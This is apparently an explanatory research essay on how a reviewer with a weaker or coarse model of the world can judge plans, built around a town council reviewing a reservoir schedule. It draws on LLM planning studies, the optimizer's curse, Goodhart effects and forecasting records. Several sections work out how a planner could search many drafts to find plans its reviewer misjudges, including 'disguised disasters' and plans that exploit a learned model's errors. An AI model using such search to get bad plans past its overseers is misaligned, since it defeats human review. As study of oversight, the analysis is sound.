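The checking program can't propose a single move in Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 solved about twice as many problems with its help. A reviewer that does no search can evidently be very useful, at least when its model of the world is perfect, as the program's was.

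Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly mattered, since repeated guessing did about as well. The results on three of the puzzles fit that conclusion. But in Blocksworld, a reviewer's explanation seems to have helped, because reporting the first error gave 87%, compared with 60% when the program reported only that the answer was wrong.

GPT-4 also had the rules, but it was a poor checker. In graph colouring, it rejected 96% of correct answers. In the Game of 24, it calculated that 82% of a set of correct expressions equalled 24 but accepted only 79%, so it sometimes got the right total and still rejected the answer. A reviewer therefore needs to apply a model without mistakes as well as have one.

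How accurate a checker has to be depends on how many of the proposals are good. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 10% of bad answers and rejected 21% of good ones. Only about 5 in 100 of its first answers were right. At those error rates it would accept 4 of the 5 good answers and about 10 of the 95 bad ones, so most of what it approved would be wrong. Its error rates in Blocksworld were not much better, at 19% and 15%, but 40 in 100 first answers were right, so it would accept 34 good plans and 11 bad ones. This probably explains why Blocksworld was the only puzzle where checking its own answers helped GPT-4.

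More search makes the problem worse if it adds mostly bad proposals, because some of them will get past the checker. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found that having language models search a branching tree of partial answers was worthwhile only when the checker was very accurate. Otherwise it did little better than generating several answers and picking one. A council with a mediocre model could be worse off with a thousand proposals than with three if the engineers sent in whatever the council's model scored highest.

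### Agents that could look ahead

If poor prediction were planners' only problem, a perfect simulator should help them a lot. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave such a simulator to nine AI models that work with images and text. Before acting, a model could try out any action in an exact copy of its environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

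Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, one did the same, and two improved by a percentage point or two. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and rose from 47% to 48% overall, with larger gains on the frozen lake (77% to 89%) and in Sokoban (6% to 14%). Requiring the models to simulate first made the results even worse. The models that struggled tended to keep replanning after each simulation without making progress.

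These agents could get perfect forecasts on request but mostly couldn't turn them into better actions. Qian and colleagues blame the agents' decisions about what to try in the simulator, how to read the result and when to stop. A reviewer with access to an excellent forecast would face the same decisions. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable one did get some benefit.

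In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether training an agent to predict better makes it act better. Several recent methods reward a language model for predicting what it will see after an action. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world. They then repeated the training with the wrong observations as targets, and again with rewards decided by a coin flip.

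| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on wrong observations became much worse at predicting but was nearly as good at the tasks as the model trained on true observations. All three kinds of training improved search by making the model consider more alternative actions and spend less time repeating itself. Training on true observations did help the model succeed at the first attempt. But in a harder version, where the model had to compose its own actions instead of choosing from a list, the model trained on true observations did worst, at 9% compared with 14% and 15% for the other two.

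Prediction may still matter to agents. The untrained model often repeated itself or attempted impossible actions, so almost any training that broke those habits would have helped. Che and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which learning to predict the true state of a Rubik's Cube helped models gain more from later training in solving it. Unlike a person holding the cube, a language model has to learn what a turn does before it can learn to solve the cube.

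### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to make prediction hard. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do, how the game responds and what the goal is. Every move they use to experiment counts against their score.

Rodionov compared four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games. The first kept notes on the game in ordinary language. The second also had to write a program that simulated the game, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth also had to test its simulation by replaying all its past moves and comparing the predictions with the actual results. All four could write and run code at any time.

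With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version that tested its simulation always performed best, though sometimes only narrowly and using much more computing. Writing a simulation without testing it didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it did worse than plain notes. Switching to a stronger model or letting it reason for longer often mattered more than the choice of version. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the agent with plain notes completed every level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The version with tests also completed every level, in less than half as many moves as the baseline, and could do so at a lower setting.

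The public games are the easy ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have seen them in training because it came out after them. ARC Prize also keeps some games private. The best AI score on those was about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). AI systems have quickly reached the point where they can often infer the rules of a small, unfamiliar world.

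The GPT-4 results are therefore weak evidence of what current systems can check. GPT-4 had complete rules but no tools, and it failed at arithmetic that a few lines of code could do. Newer agents write that code themselves, and in Rodionov's study they also worked out the rules it had to follow. His results still support the older finding that an outside test of an agent's beliefs is useful, especially when the agent is weaker.

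Reviewers can run the test used in the ARC games without understanding the game, because they only have to replay the recorded moves and notice when a prediction and the record disagree. A council could likewise have the engineers' simulation predict each of the last fifty springs. But as Rodionov warns, a simulation that matches the record may still be wrong about situations outside it. If nobody has ever lowered the reservoir by two metres in spring, the council still couldn't be sure how it would refill from there, even if the simulation predicted all fifty springs correctly.

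## How badly can a weaker model mislead a reviewer?

A simulation that reproduces fifty ordinary springs may still be slightly wrong about a reservoir two metres lower than usual. The effect of a slight error on a review can range from none to ruinous. Simple mathematical cases show how such errors build up over a long forecast, how they distort a choice between plans, and what happens if the planner looks for plans the reviewer will misjudge.

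### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the council forecasts the reservoir week by week for the 20 weeks up to the end of June. At each step, its model gives a probability to every state the reservoir could be in a week later. Let e be the most that the model's probability for any event can differ from the true one in a single step, a measure called total variation distance. If e is 0.01, every probability the model gives for the coming week is within one percentage point of the true one.

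The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can accumulate. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the tightest possible version by keeping track of how much probability the model and the world agree about. After one step they agree about at least 1 − e of it. At least the same share of that agreement survives the next step, so after H steps at least (1 − e)^H is left. The council's estimate of the chance of success, or of any other outcome, can therefore be wrong by at most

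1 − (1 − e)^H

With e = 0.01 and H = 20, the limit is 0.18, or 18 percentage points. If the true chance that the reservoir fails to refill is 30%, the council's estimate could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. The two-metre plan is worth approving only when that chance is below 40%, so an error of one percentage point a week could reverse the decision. With an error of five points a week, the limit after 20 weeks is 64 points, and the forecast is nearly worthless.

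These limits are worst cases. Lobel and Parr show that the limit can be reached, using an example in which something never breaks but the model gives it a small chance of breaking at every step. The errors all point the same way and nothing corrects them. A council that expects too much rain in April and too little in May will be misled less, because its errors partly cancel. But the lemma applies only if the error is no larger than e in every situation the plan might lead to, and a good record over past springs can't establish that.

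Errors do more damage when a plan is meant to produce a benefit at every step, because an early mistake carries into the forecast of every later benefit. The upper limit on the total error then grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers use their learned models to predict fewer than ten steps ahead.

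A reviewer's worst-case error is twice as large when comparing two plans as when judging one, because the reviewer may overrate one plan and underrate the other. In the 20-week example, the council is guaranteed to rank two plans correctly only if their chances of success differ by more than 36 percentage points. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some ranking mistakes are almost unavoidable when a planner can adjust its behaviour continuously, for example by opening the gates with any probability between 0 and 1. Unless the model matches the true ranking of all possible policies exactly, it must reverse the order of at least one pair.

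Many such pairs will be so close that the mistake hardly matters, so the paper also calculates how long a plan can be before serious reversals become possible. Let each step of a plan pay between 0 and 1, and call a reversal serious if one plan is really better by more than 1 while the model rates the other better by more than 1. With e = 0.01, this cannot happen in plans of up to 11 steps. With e = 0.04, the safe length is 6 steps. (These are effective lengths, since the calculation gives later steps less weight.)

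### Choosing among honest plans

A reviewer can also go wrong by choosing the plan that looks best, even if every planner is honest. In a simple model, the true worth of plans follows a standard normal distribution, so the average plan is worth 0, about two thirds are worth between −1 and 1, and about one in 44 is worth less than −2. The reviewer's rating of a plan is its true worth plus an error, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. When s = 1, the errors vary as much as the plans' true worth.

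Given ten random plans, a perfect reviewer picks the best one, which is worth 1.54 on average. The weaker reviewer's ratings vary more than the plans' true worth, with a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the highest of its ten ratings averages 1.54 × √(1 + s²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of any rating reflects true worth and the rest is error, so the plan it picks is worth 1.54/√(1 + s²) on average.

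| Reviewer's error (s) | What the reviewer expects | What the chosen plan is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 |

Even the reviewer whose errors are twice as large as the differences between plans does much better than picking at random, which would yield 0, but they expect five times as much as they get.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this kind of disappointment its name. It occurs because a plan is more likely to get the highest rating if the reviewer has overrated it, even though the reviewer is as likely to underrate any particular plan as to overrate it. If three options are all worth 0 and s = 1, the highest rating averages 0.85, and all of that is error. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly the best, but by less than the paper first reported. For three options whose true values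 are one unit apart, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. The reviewer picks the best of those three 73% of the time.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse affects the estimate, not the decision. This holds for the choice among the ten plans, since nobody with the same information could choose better. But a reviewer usually must also decide whether to carry out any plan at all. Suppose a plan is worth carrying out only if its value exceeds 1.5 on the same scale. A reviewer with s = 1 who accepts a rating of 2.18 without correcting it will go ahead, although plans with that rating are worth only 1.09 on average.

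The same thing happens when plans arrive one at a time, because approval is a form of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which analyses AI systems that propose changes to themselves, includes a case where every proposal does harm. If each proposal is worth −1 and a reviewer with s = 1 approves whatever they rate above 0, about 16% of the proposals get through. On average, the reviewer overrates these by 1.53 and so believes they are worth about 0.5.

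Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which combine each rating with what the reviewer already knew about such plans. In the example, the reviewer should divide every rating by 1 + s². If all the ratings are equally uncertain, this removes the overconfidence without changing the ranking. If some plans are harder to predict than others, it can change the choice. A familiar plan with a rating of 1.5 and s = 0.5 is worth 1.2 on average, while an unfamiliar one with a rating of 2.4 and s = 2 is worth only 0.48. But the reviewer has to know s, and people with a weak model of a subject may not know how weak it is.

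### Plans chosen to fool the reviewer

So far, the planners have chosen what to submit without regard to the reviewer's mistakes. A disguised disaster is a plan truly worth less than −2 that the reviewer rates above 1. The reviewer has to overrate such a plan by more than 3, and with s = 1, only about 13 random plans in a million are disguised disasters. If the reviewer approved every plan it rated above 1, about one approval in 18,000 would be a disguised disaster. A council that votes on a few honest proposals a year can ignore a risk that small.

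A planner must search about 77,000 random drafts on average to find one of these plans, and a search of a million drafts is practically certain to succeed. A computer can draft a million schedules, which an office of engineers couldn't do by hand. The planner also has to know how the reviewer will rate each draft, which it could learn from a copy of the reviewer's model or a long record of past decisions.

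The number of disguised disasters depends strongly on the size of the reviewer's errors. There are about 1,100 per million plans at s = 2, more than eighty times as many as at s = 1, but only about 4 per trillion at s = 0.5. A reviewer with an imperfect model can therefore make this kind of search hopeless, at least when the errors follow a normal distribution.

A planner that aims only for approval is much less dangerous in this example. If it submits the plan the reviewer rates highest out of a million random ones, the rating will be about 6.9 and the plan's true value about 3.4. That is still far better than the best of ten honest plans, because when errors are normally distributed, a plan with a very high rating is usually very good. The reviewer's ignorance does serious harm only if the planner has a goal that is bad for the reviewer, or if large errors are more common than in a normal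 distribution.

### When very large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed, but much more common when the distribution has heavy tails. A reviewer's errors could be heavy-tailed if the reviewer understands most plans moderately well and a few not at all.

Suppose the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for most plans, but 10 for the one plan in a thousand that it misunderstands. This behaves like a heavy tail over the range that matters here. If the reviewer sees ten honest plans, there is only a 1% chance that it misunderstands any of them, so it will hardly notice the problem. In a million drafts, it misunderstands about a thousand, and one of those will almost certainly get the highest rating. That rating will be about 33, while the plan is worth about 0.3 on average. A planner who submits the highest-rated of a million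 drafts therefore delivers a worse plan than one who submits the highest-rated of ten, even with no wish to do harm.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the plans' true values, and study what happens as the reviewer raises the rating required for acceptance. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the accepted plans get better without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the accepted plans end up no better than average, because an extreme rating is almost always the result of an extreme error.

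*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a reviewer who picks the highest-rated of N plans when plan quality has an upper limit. If the rating errors are normally distributed, the chosen plan's quality approaches that limit as N grows. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off below the limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, quality improves for a while, then falls back towards the average.

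The choice can even be worse than random if the largest errors occur on the worst plans. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen with normally distributed errors. It seems a realistic danger in reviewing plans, since drastic plans can do the most damage and reviewers have the least experience with them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise distinguishes cases where selecting for a flawed measure becomes useless from cases where it becomes harmful.

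Most of the evidence on whether reviewers' errors have heavy tails concerns reward models, which are AI systems trained to score other AI systems' outputs in place of a human judge. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. Their theorem about light tails assumes that errors don't depend on true quality, but they caution that errors probably do. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. Choosing the highest-scored answer rarely backfired, and every failure was in coding.

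The researchers also found a failure in mathematics when a reward model called Tulu scored answers without the questions. Its choices were most accurate when it picked from 4 answers, and about 6 percentage points less accurate when it picked from 256. The unfamiliar format seems to have mattered more than the missing question, because the decline almost disappeared when they put a placeholder where the question should have been.

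### Planners that exploit learned models

A planner can exploit errors in a model without intending to deceive. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies programs that plan with learned world models. In one task, called Wall, a simulated agent has to go through a door into another room. The planner starts with 300 random sequences of actions and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the 30 predicted to end nearest the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

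The researchers carried out the current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the outcomes the model predicted kept improving. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall.

The trouble on Wall was traced to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent. Longer searches found plans that relied on this error, with actions that were much too large, even though the planner was given no information about the mistake and no reward for finding it.

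Wall was one of the worst cases among the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of the combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

A reviewer with an exact copy of the planner's world model would have approved the bad plans on the Wall task, because the model predicted that they would work. Several methods of spotting failures from the model's own predictions did little better than guessing on Wall. A small additional network was more effective. Given two successive states from the model's forecast, it estimated how much movement would be needed to get from one to the other, and the planner then marked down plans whose actions didn't match. The network couldn't forecast anything and was less than a twentieth the size of the world model's predictive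 part, but it raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76%. It was less useful where the model didn't mislead the planner in this way, and in one of those cases success fell from 67% to 52%.

The results on Wall show that the harm depends on both the size of the model's error and how the planner selected the plan. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%. But stopping the search at round 11 raised it to 56% without correcting anything, and the small network came close to the corrected model by changing which plans the search kept. Tian and colleagues warn that a model can pass the usual accuracy tests and still have this weakness. Similarly, a council that checked its forecasts against ordinary proposals would learn how large its errors usually are, but not how well it would judge a schedule that the engineers had picked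 out of thousands because the council's own model rated it highly.

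## Can a coarse model predict the consequences a reviewer cares about?

A coarse model leaves out detail and predicts only some features of the outcome. Every model that people use to review plans is coarse to some degree. Leaving out a detail does no harm if nothing the reviewer cares about depends on it. For example, a council that wants to know whether its reservoir will refill doesn't have to predict how muddy the water will be. But it is hard to know in advance which details can safely be left out.

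### Merging situations that lead to the same result

In reinforcement learning, state abstraction means merging detailed states into coarser ones. It is safe to merge two states if every action brings the same immediate benefit in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Suppose a full description of the reservoir includes the water's level, its temperature and the number of boats. If temperature and boats don't affect how the level changes after the gates open, the council can safely ignore them.

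Few states match exactly, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) requires only that grouped states be similar, and proves limits on how far the resulting decisions can fall short of the best ones. Suppose the chance that the reservoir fails to refill is 29% from a level of 14.0 metres and 31% from 13.9. A council that treats both levels as "about 14 metres" and uses 30% is wrong by one percentage point. It still reaches the right verdict on the two-metre plan, because that verdict changes only at 40%.

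The paper also points out that exact merging often requires solving the whole problem first. For instance, one method groups states if each action has the same ultimate value in all of them, which requires already knowing those values. Similarly, a reviewer needs some knowledge of rivers to be sure that temperature doesn't matter. But a hydrologist could settle that once, and the council could then use the simpler description for years.

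### Fewer plans and fewer questions

How much a model can leave out depends on what people will use it for. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. They consider policies, which are plans that specify what to do in every state. A standard way to evaluate a policy is to update the value of each state repeatedly:

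new value of a state = expected (benefit of the next step + γ × value of the next state)

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later benefits less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of ways to value states if every such update gives the same result in both models.

Suppose that under the two-metre plan the reservoir has a 40% chance of being full and clear at the end of June, a 30% chance of being full but muddy, and a 30% chance of not being full. The council's model puts these chances at 70%, zero and 30%. A reservoir that isn't full costs the town £2 million on average, because half of all summers are dry enough to cause a £4 million shortage. If mud costs nothing, the expected loss is £0.6 million under either set of chances, so the council's mistake about mud is harmless. But if muddy water costs £1 million to treat, the true expected loss is £0.9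 million, while the council's estimate is still £0.6 million. Adding the plan's £0.4 million in expected flood losses brings the true total to £1.3 million and the council's to £1 million. The status quo costs £1.2 million if its water would stay clear, so the council approves a plan it should reject.

Grimm and colleagues also show that as the set of policies and ways of valuing states grows, fewer models remain acceptable, until only the perfect one is left. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete model contains 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently. Each pairing of one policy with one way of valuing states puts at most 20 constraints on them.

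A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), relaxes the requirement so that the model only has to give each policy the right long-run value. The model can be completely wrong about anything that never affects that value, such as the background of an image. The paper proves that the best policy according to such a model is also the best in the real world, and that many imperfect models can meet the requirement even when it covers every possible policy. The agents that Richens and colleagues studied had to learn the world's probabilities because they pursued many different goals. A regulator who judges every plan by one fixed standard could use a less complete model, as long as much of the world is irrelevant to that standard.

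The guarantee covers only the policies in the set. If the set omits even one policy, a model can be right about all the others and wrong about that one, which might be the best. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives the correct value for every policy that always takes the same action in a given state, but the wrong value for some policies that choose actions at random.

MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict only what it needs for planning, has this weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the predictions of 80 copies of the program, trained on three simple games, including balancing a pole on a cart, with the games' true rules. The learned models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and they got worse as the policy differed more from those that had produced the training data. MuZero's search partly avoided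 the problem by favouring moves that the program already rated highly, where the model was more accurate. A reviewer doesn't have this protection, because the planner chooses what to submit.

### When a summary is enough to predict the effect of an action

Coarse models often replace many small things with a total or an average. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, studied when people can use such a summary to predict the effects of actions. In their example, a campaign can show 99 voters one, both or neither of two adverts. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the adverts in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for every vote, while the coarse one has only each group's total and the election result.

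There are two ways to predict what an advert will do. A pollster can work out the effect on each voter and then add up the votes, or put the advert straight into the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both methods give the same probabilities for every allowed action:

summary of (the action's result in the detailed model) = the matching action's result in the coarse model

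A council that describes a flood only by its total volume of water fails this test, because a week of steady rain and a one-night storm can send the same volume down the valley with very different results. Beckers and Halpern warn against adding variables together when different combinations with the same sum have different effects.

Their example also assumes that the campaign can only use adverts. If it could win over one particular voter, it would be unclear how to represent this in the coarse model, which has only group totals. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes some such actions as partial interventions on a coarse variable. The definition of an exact transformation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) allows some detailed actions to have no coarse counterpart.

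Theorists still disagree about which conditions a coarse model should meet. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example of a model that satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions but doesn't preserve valid predictions about interventions. The paper proposes judging models by whether they preserve those predictions. That test would suit reviewers, since a plan is an intervention and they need to know what it would change.

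### Laws that rule out a result

A bounding argument uses a known law to show that no plan of a certain kind can achieve a certain result. For example, turning lead into gold means removing three protons from each nucleus, because lead has 82 and gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and involve roughly a million times too little energy to remove protons. An investor can therefore reject any plan to make gold from lead by ordinary chemistry without reading the recipe, even if the chemist knows far more chemistry than the investor does.

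More search won't help the planner make gold, although a planner who tries a million recipes might find one that a reviewer overrates.

The council could use the same kind of argument. Suppose the engineers wanted to lower the water by six metres and promised to refill the reservoir by the end of June. If refilling it took 18 million cubic metres and the wettest spring on record brought only 12 million, they would need 50% more water than the record to keep their promise. No schedule for the gates can change that, because gates only let water out. Bounds can also show how far harm could extend. Engineers can map how far the water would spread if a full dam collapsed, and a house well above the mapped flood level is safe from the reservoir's water whatever anyone does with the gates.

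However, a bound applies only to the question it was derived for. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported that lead nuclei passing very close to one another in the Large Hadron Collider had lost protons and turned into gold, about 29 trillionths of a gram over four years. This doesn't break the rule about chemistry, but an investor who had remembered the rule as "lead can't become gold" would have been wrong. The council made a similar mistake when it treated a true limit on how much water the space could hold as a limit on how many floods the two-metre plan could prevent, and so expected the plan to prevent only a tenth of them.

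### Using past projects to predict a new one

Another way to avoid detailed prediction is to ask how similar plans turned out. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli schools. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this all along, but had given the same sort of estimate as everyone else. The project took eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), where they called a forecast built from a plan's details the inside view and one based on similar cases the outside view.

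Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of completed projects, finds out how far their results departed from the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found that costs had exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used such records to advise Britain's Department for Transport on how much to add to promoters' estimates:

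| Type of project | Added for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Added for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

A planned tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of £255 million, but a budget with an 80% chance of being enough came to £400 million. A reviewer could calculate the £400 million figure without knowing anything about trams.

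Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed Flyvbjerg's evidence in 2018, objecting among other things that the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Projects change between an early estimate and a signed contract, so some of the added cost comes from those changes rather than from forecasting error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that overruns should be measured from the estimate in use when somebody decides to build. That measure is more useful to a reviewer, who has to decide using that estimate, though it doesn't show why the costs grew. In a separate test on real projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted cost and duration better than the usual methods, including simulation.

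The method can correct an estimate without helping to rank plans. Two rival tram proposals get the same percentage added to their costs, even if one has competent managers and the other doesn't.

### Experts, trends and secret information

Crude forecasts have also done well in politics and economics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living. Many of the forecasts were about whether something, such as a country's growth rate, would rise, fall or stay much the same. On average, the experts were less accurate than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. They also did little better than well-informed people from other fields.

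The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's best forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, despite working without access to that material. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin concluded that the comparison was unfair because an algorithm had combined the volunteers' forecasts, while the analysts' forecasts came from a thinly traded prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. When the volunteers used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts.

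Equal accuracy without secret information is still impressive. But the questions had to have answers that everyone could later confirm, so the result may not apply to plans whose consequences depend on one hidden fact, such as a leaking gate.

Both of these comparisons were mostly about what would happen, not what a particular plan would change.

### Good forecasts and good advice

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the strategy game Freeciv to test these abilities separately in AI systems. The systems had to forecast how rival civilisations would develop, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each one was, and predict what would change if the researchers altered the game, for example by destroying cities.

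Four of the models then acted as advisers. In each of 36 game worlds, another AI agent drew up a plan and revised it after hearing from an adviser. The researchers played out every plan four times for 20 turns and compared the scores with those of a plan the agent had revised without advice. The percentages below show how far each model got from a simple baseline towards an estimated ceiling.

| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain in game score |
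|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 |

Kimi was the best forecaster, but its advice helped least. The gains from all four models' advice are consistent with zero, but the difference between Opus and Kimi is clearer, with Opus ahead by 1.94 points (95% interval 0.55 to 3.54). The models rank in the same order by gain as they do for inferring hidden facts, though with only four models, that would happen by chance one time in 24.

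One case shows how an adviser can help despite a poor forecast. The agent had decided to abandon two undefended cities because it believed their loss was certain. Opus pointed out that the probability it was relying on assumed an enemy attack, and recommended strengthening the defences. The revised plan scored 22 points more on average and saved two extra cities. Yet Opus had given the original plan a 90% chance of scoring at least 132, but it scored between 83 and 111. Li and colleagues chose this case after seeing that it had gone well, and they also report one in which Sol's advice to take precautions lowered the score by 8 points.

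The advisers in these cases helped make plans rather than review them. In a closer test of reviewing, Li and colleagues chose among six finished plans using only an adviser's forecasts, and found no clear gain with any of the four advisers. One possible reason is that most of the eleven models in the wider benchmark could predict the direction of a change better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. A reviewer with that ability might know that a plan will reduce floods and increase shortages, but not whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

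Comparing two plans can be much easier when one is far better. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, built a system that worked out the rules of a survival game from a single attempt and wrote them as short pieces of code. When the researchers mixed the true next state with 6 to 10 impossible ones, the learned model rated the true one most likely only 19% of the time, versus 8.5% for random guessing. But it correctly ranked two plans in each of three tasks, some of which took more than 30 steps.

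In one task, making a pickaxe first yielded three stones and mining at once yielded none, in both the real game and the model. In another, making a sword before fighting zombies scored 2.0 in the real game and fighting them immediately scored 1.0, while the model predicted 2.03 and 1.67. The model ranked these two plans correctly but underestimated the difference between them by nearly two thirds, so it might well have misranked a closer pair. Three correct rankings are also weak evidence, since random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

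### Plans outside the coarse model

How good a base rate is depends on which past cases the council chooses. Suppose it finds 40 other reservoirs whose operators lowered the water in spring, and 12 of them failed to refill by the end of June. That gives 30%, which matches the engineers' figure, and the council needed no hydrology to get it. But suppose snowmelt feeds 20 of these reservoirs, of which 2 failed, and rain feeds the other 20, of which 10 failed. The chance of failure is now either 10% or 50%, and the verdict on the two-metre plan depends on which group the council's reservoir belongs to. The council needs to understand how reservoirs fill to see that the source of the water matters more than, say, the age of the dam.

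A plan that works in a new way may have no comparable cases. In 1950, a reviewer could have learned about the risks of fire and poisoning from the record of earlier refrigerants, but not about the risk to the ozone layer. The reviewer could still compare the plan with other new technologies, but that class is too broad to help much in predicting the effects of any particular one.

A planner can also get better results by causing harm that the coarse model leaves out. The Wall experiments showed that a long search can exploit a model's errors, but this problem can arise even when every prediction in the model is correct. If the engineers' software counts only floods and shortages, it might recommend keeping the reservoir full until a storm approaches, then releasing two metres of water in one night. That schedule would score well on both but send a surge through the village downstream. This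 could happen without the engineers wishing the village any harm, because the software gives the surge no weight.

One remedy is to limit the planner to actions that the coarse model covers, as Beckers and Halpern's example limits the campaign to adverts. For example, the council could approve the plan on condition that the level never falls by more than ten centimetres a day. This would rule out the surge without requiring a model of the village, but it would also rule out some good schedules, including any that need a fast release before a storm. The council would also have to suspect the danger before it could think of the condition.

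## How accurate are environmental impact forecasts, and does agency review improve them?

Comparing planners' old forecasts with the results can show what their models leave out. Since 1970 governments have required written predictions of how dams, motorways, power stations and housing estates would affect their surroundings, and researchers have checked some of these predictions against the finished projects.

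In environmental impact assessment, a public agency considers a forecast of a project's effects before deciding whether the project can go ahead. The proponent, the party seeking approval, often makes the forecast. Proponents usually have more data than the agency about the site and the design, and may employ more specialists.

*Environmental impact assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) connects the procedure with a "rational model" of planning, in which planners set objectives, design several versions of a project, predict the effects of each and use the predictions to choose. This is the reservoir calculation on a much larger scale, and it works only if the predictions are accurate and specific enough to tell one version from another.

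### Who writes the forecast and who checks it

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) applies to projects that federal agencies build, fund or approve. If a project is likely to have significant effects, the agency must produce an environmental impact statement, a report on those effects and feasible alternatives. Smaller projects get a shorter assessment, or none if they belong to a class the agency has already exempted.

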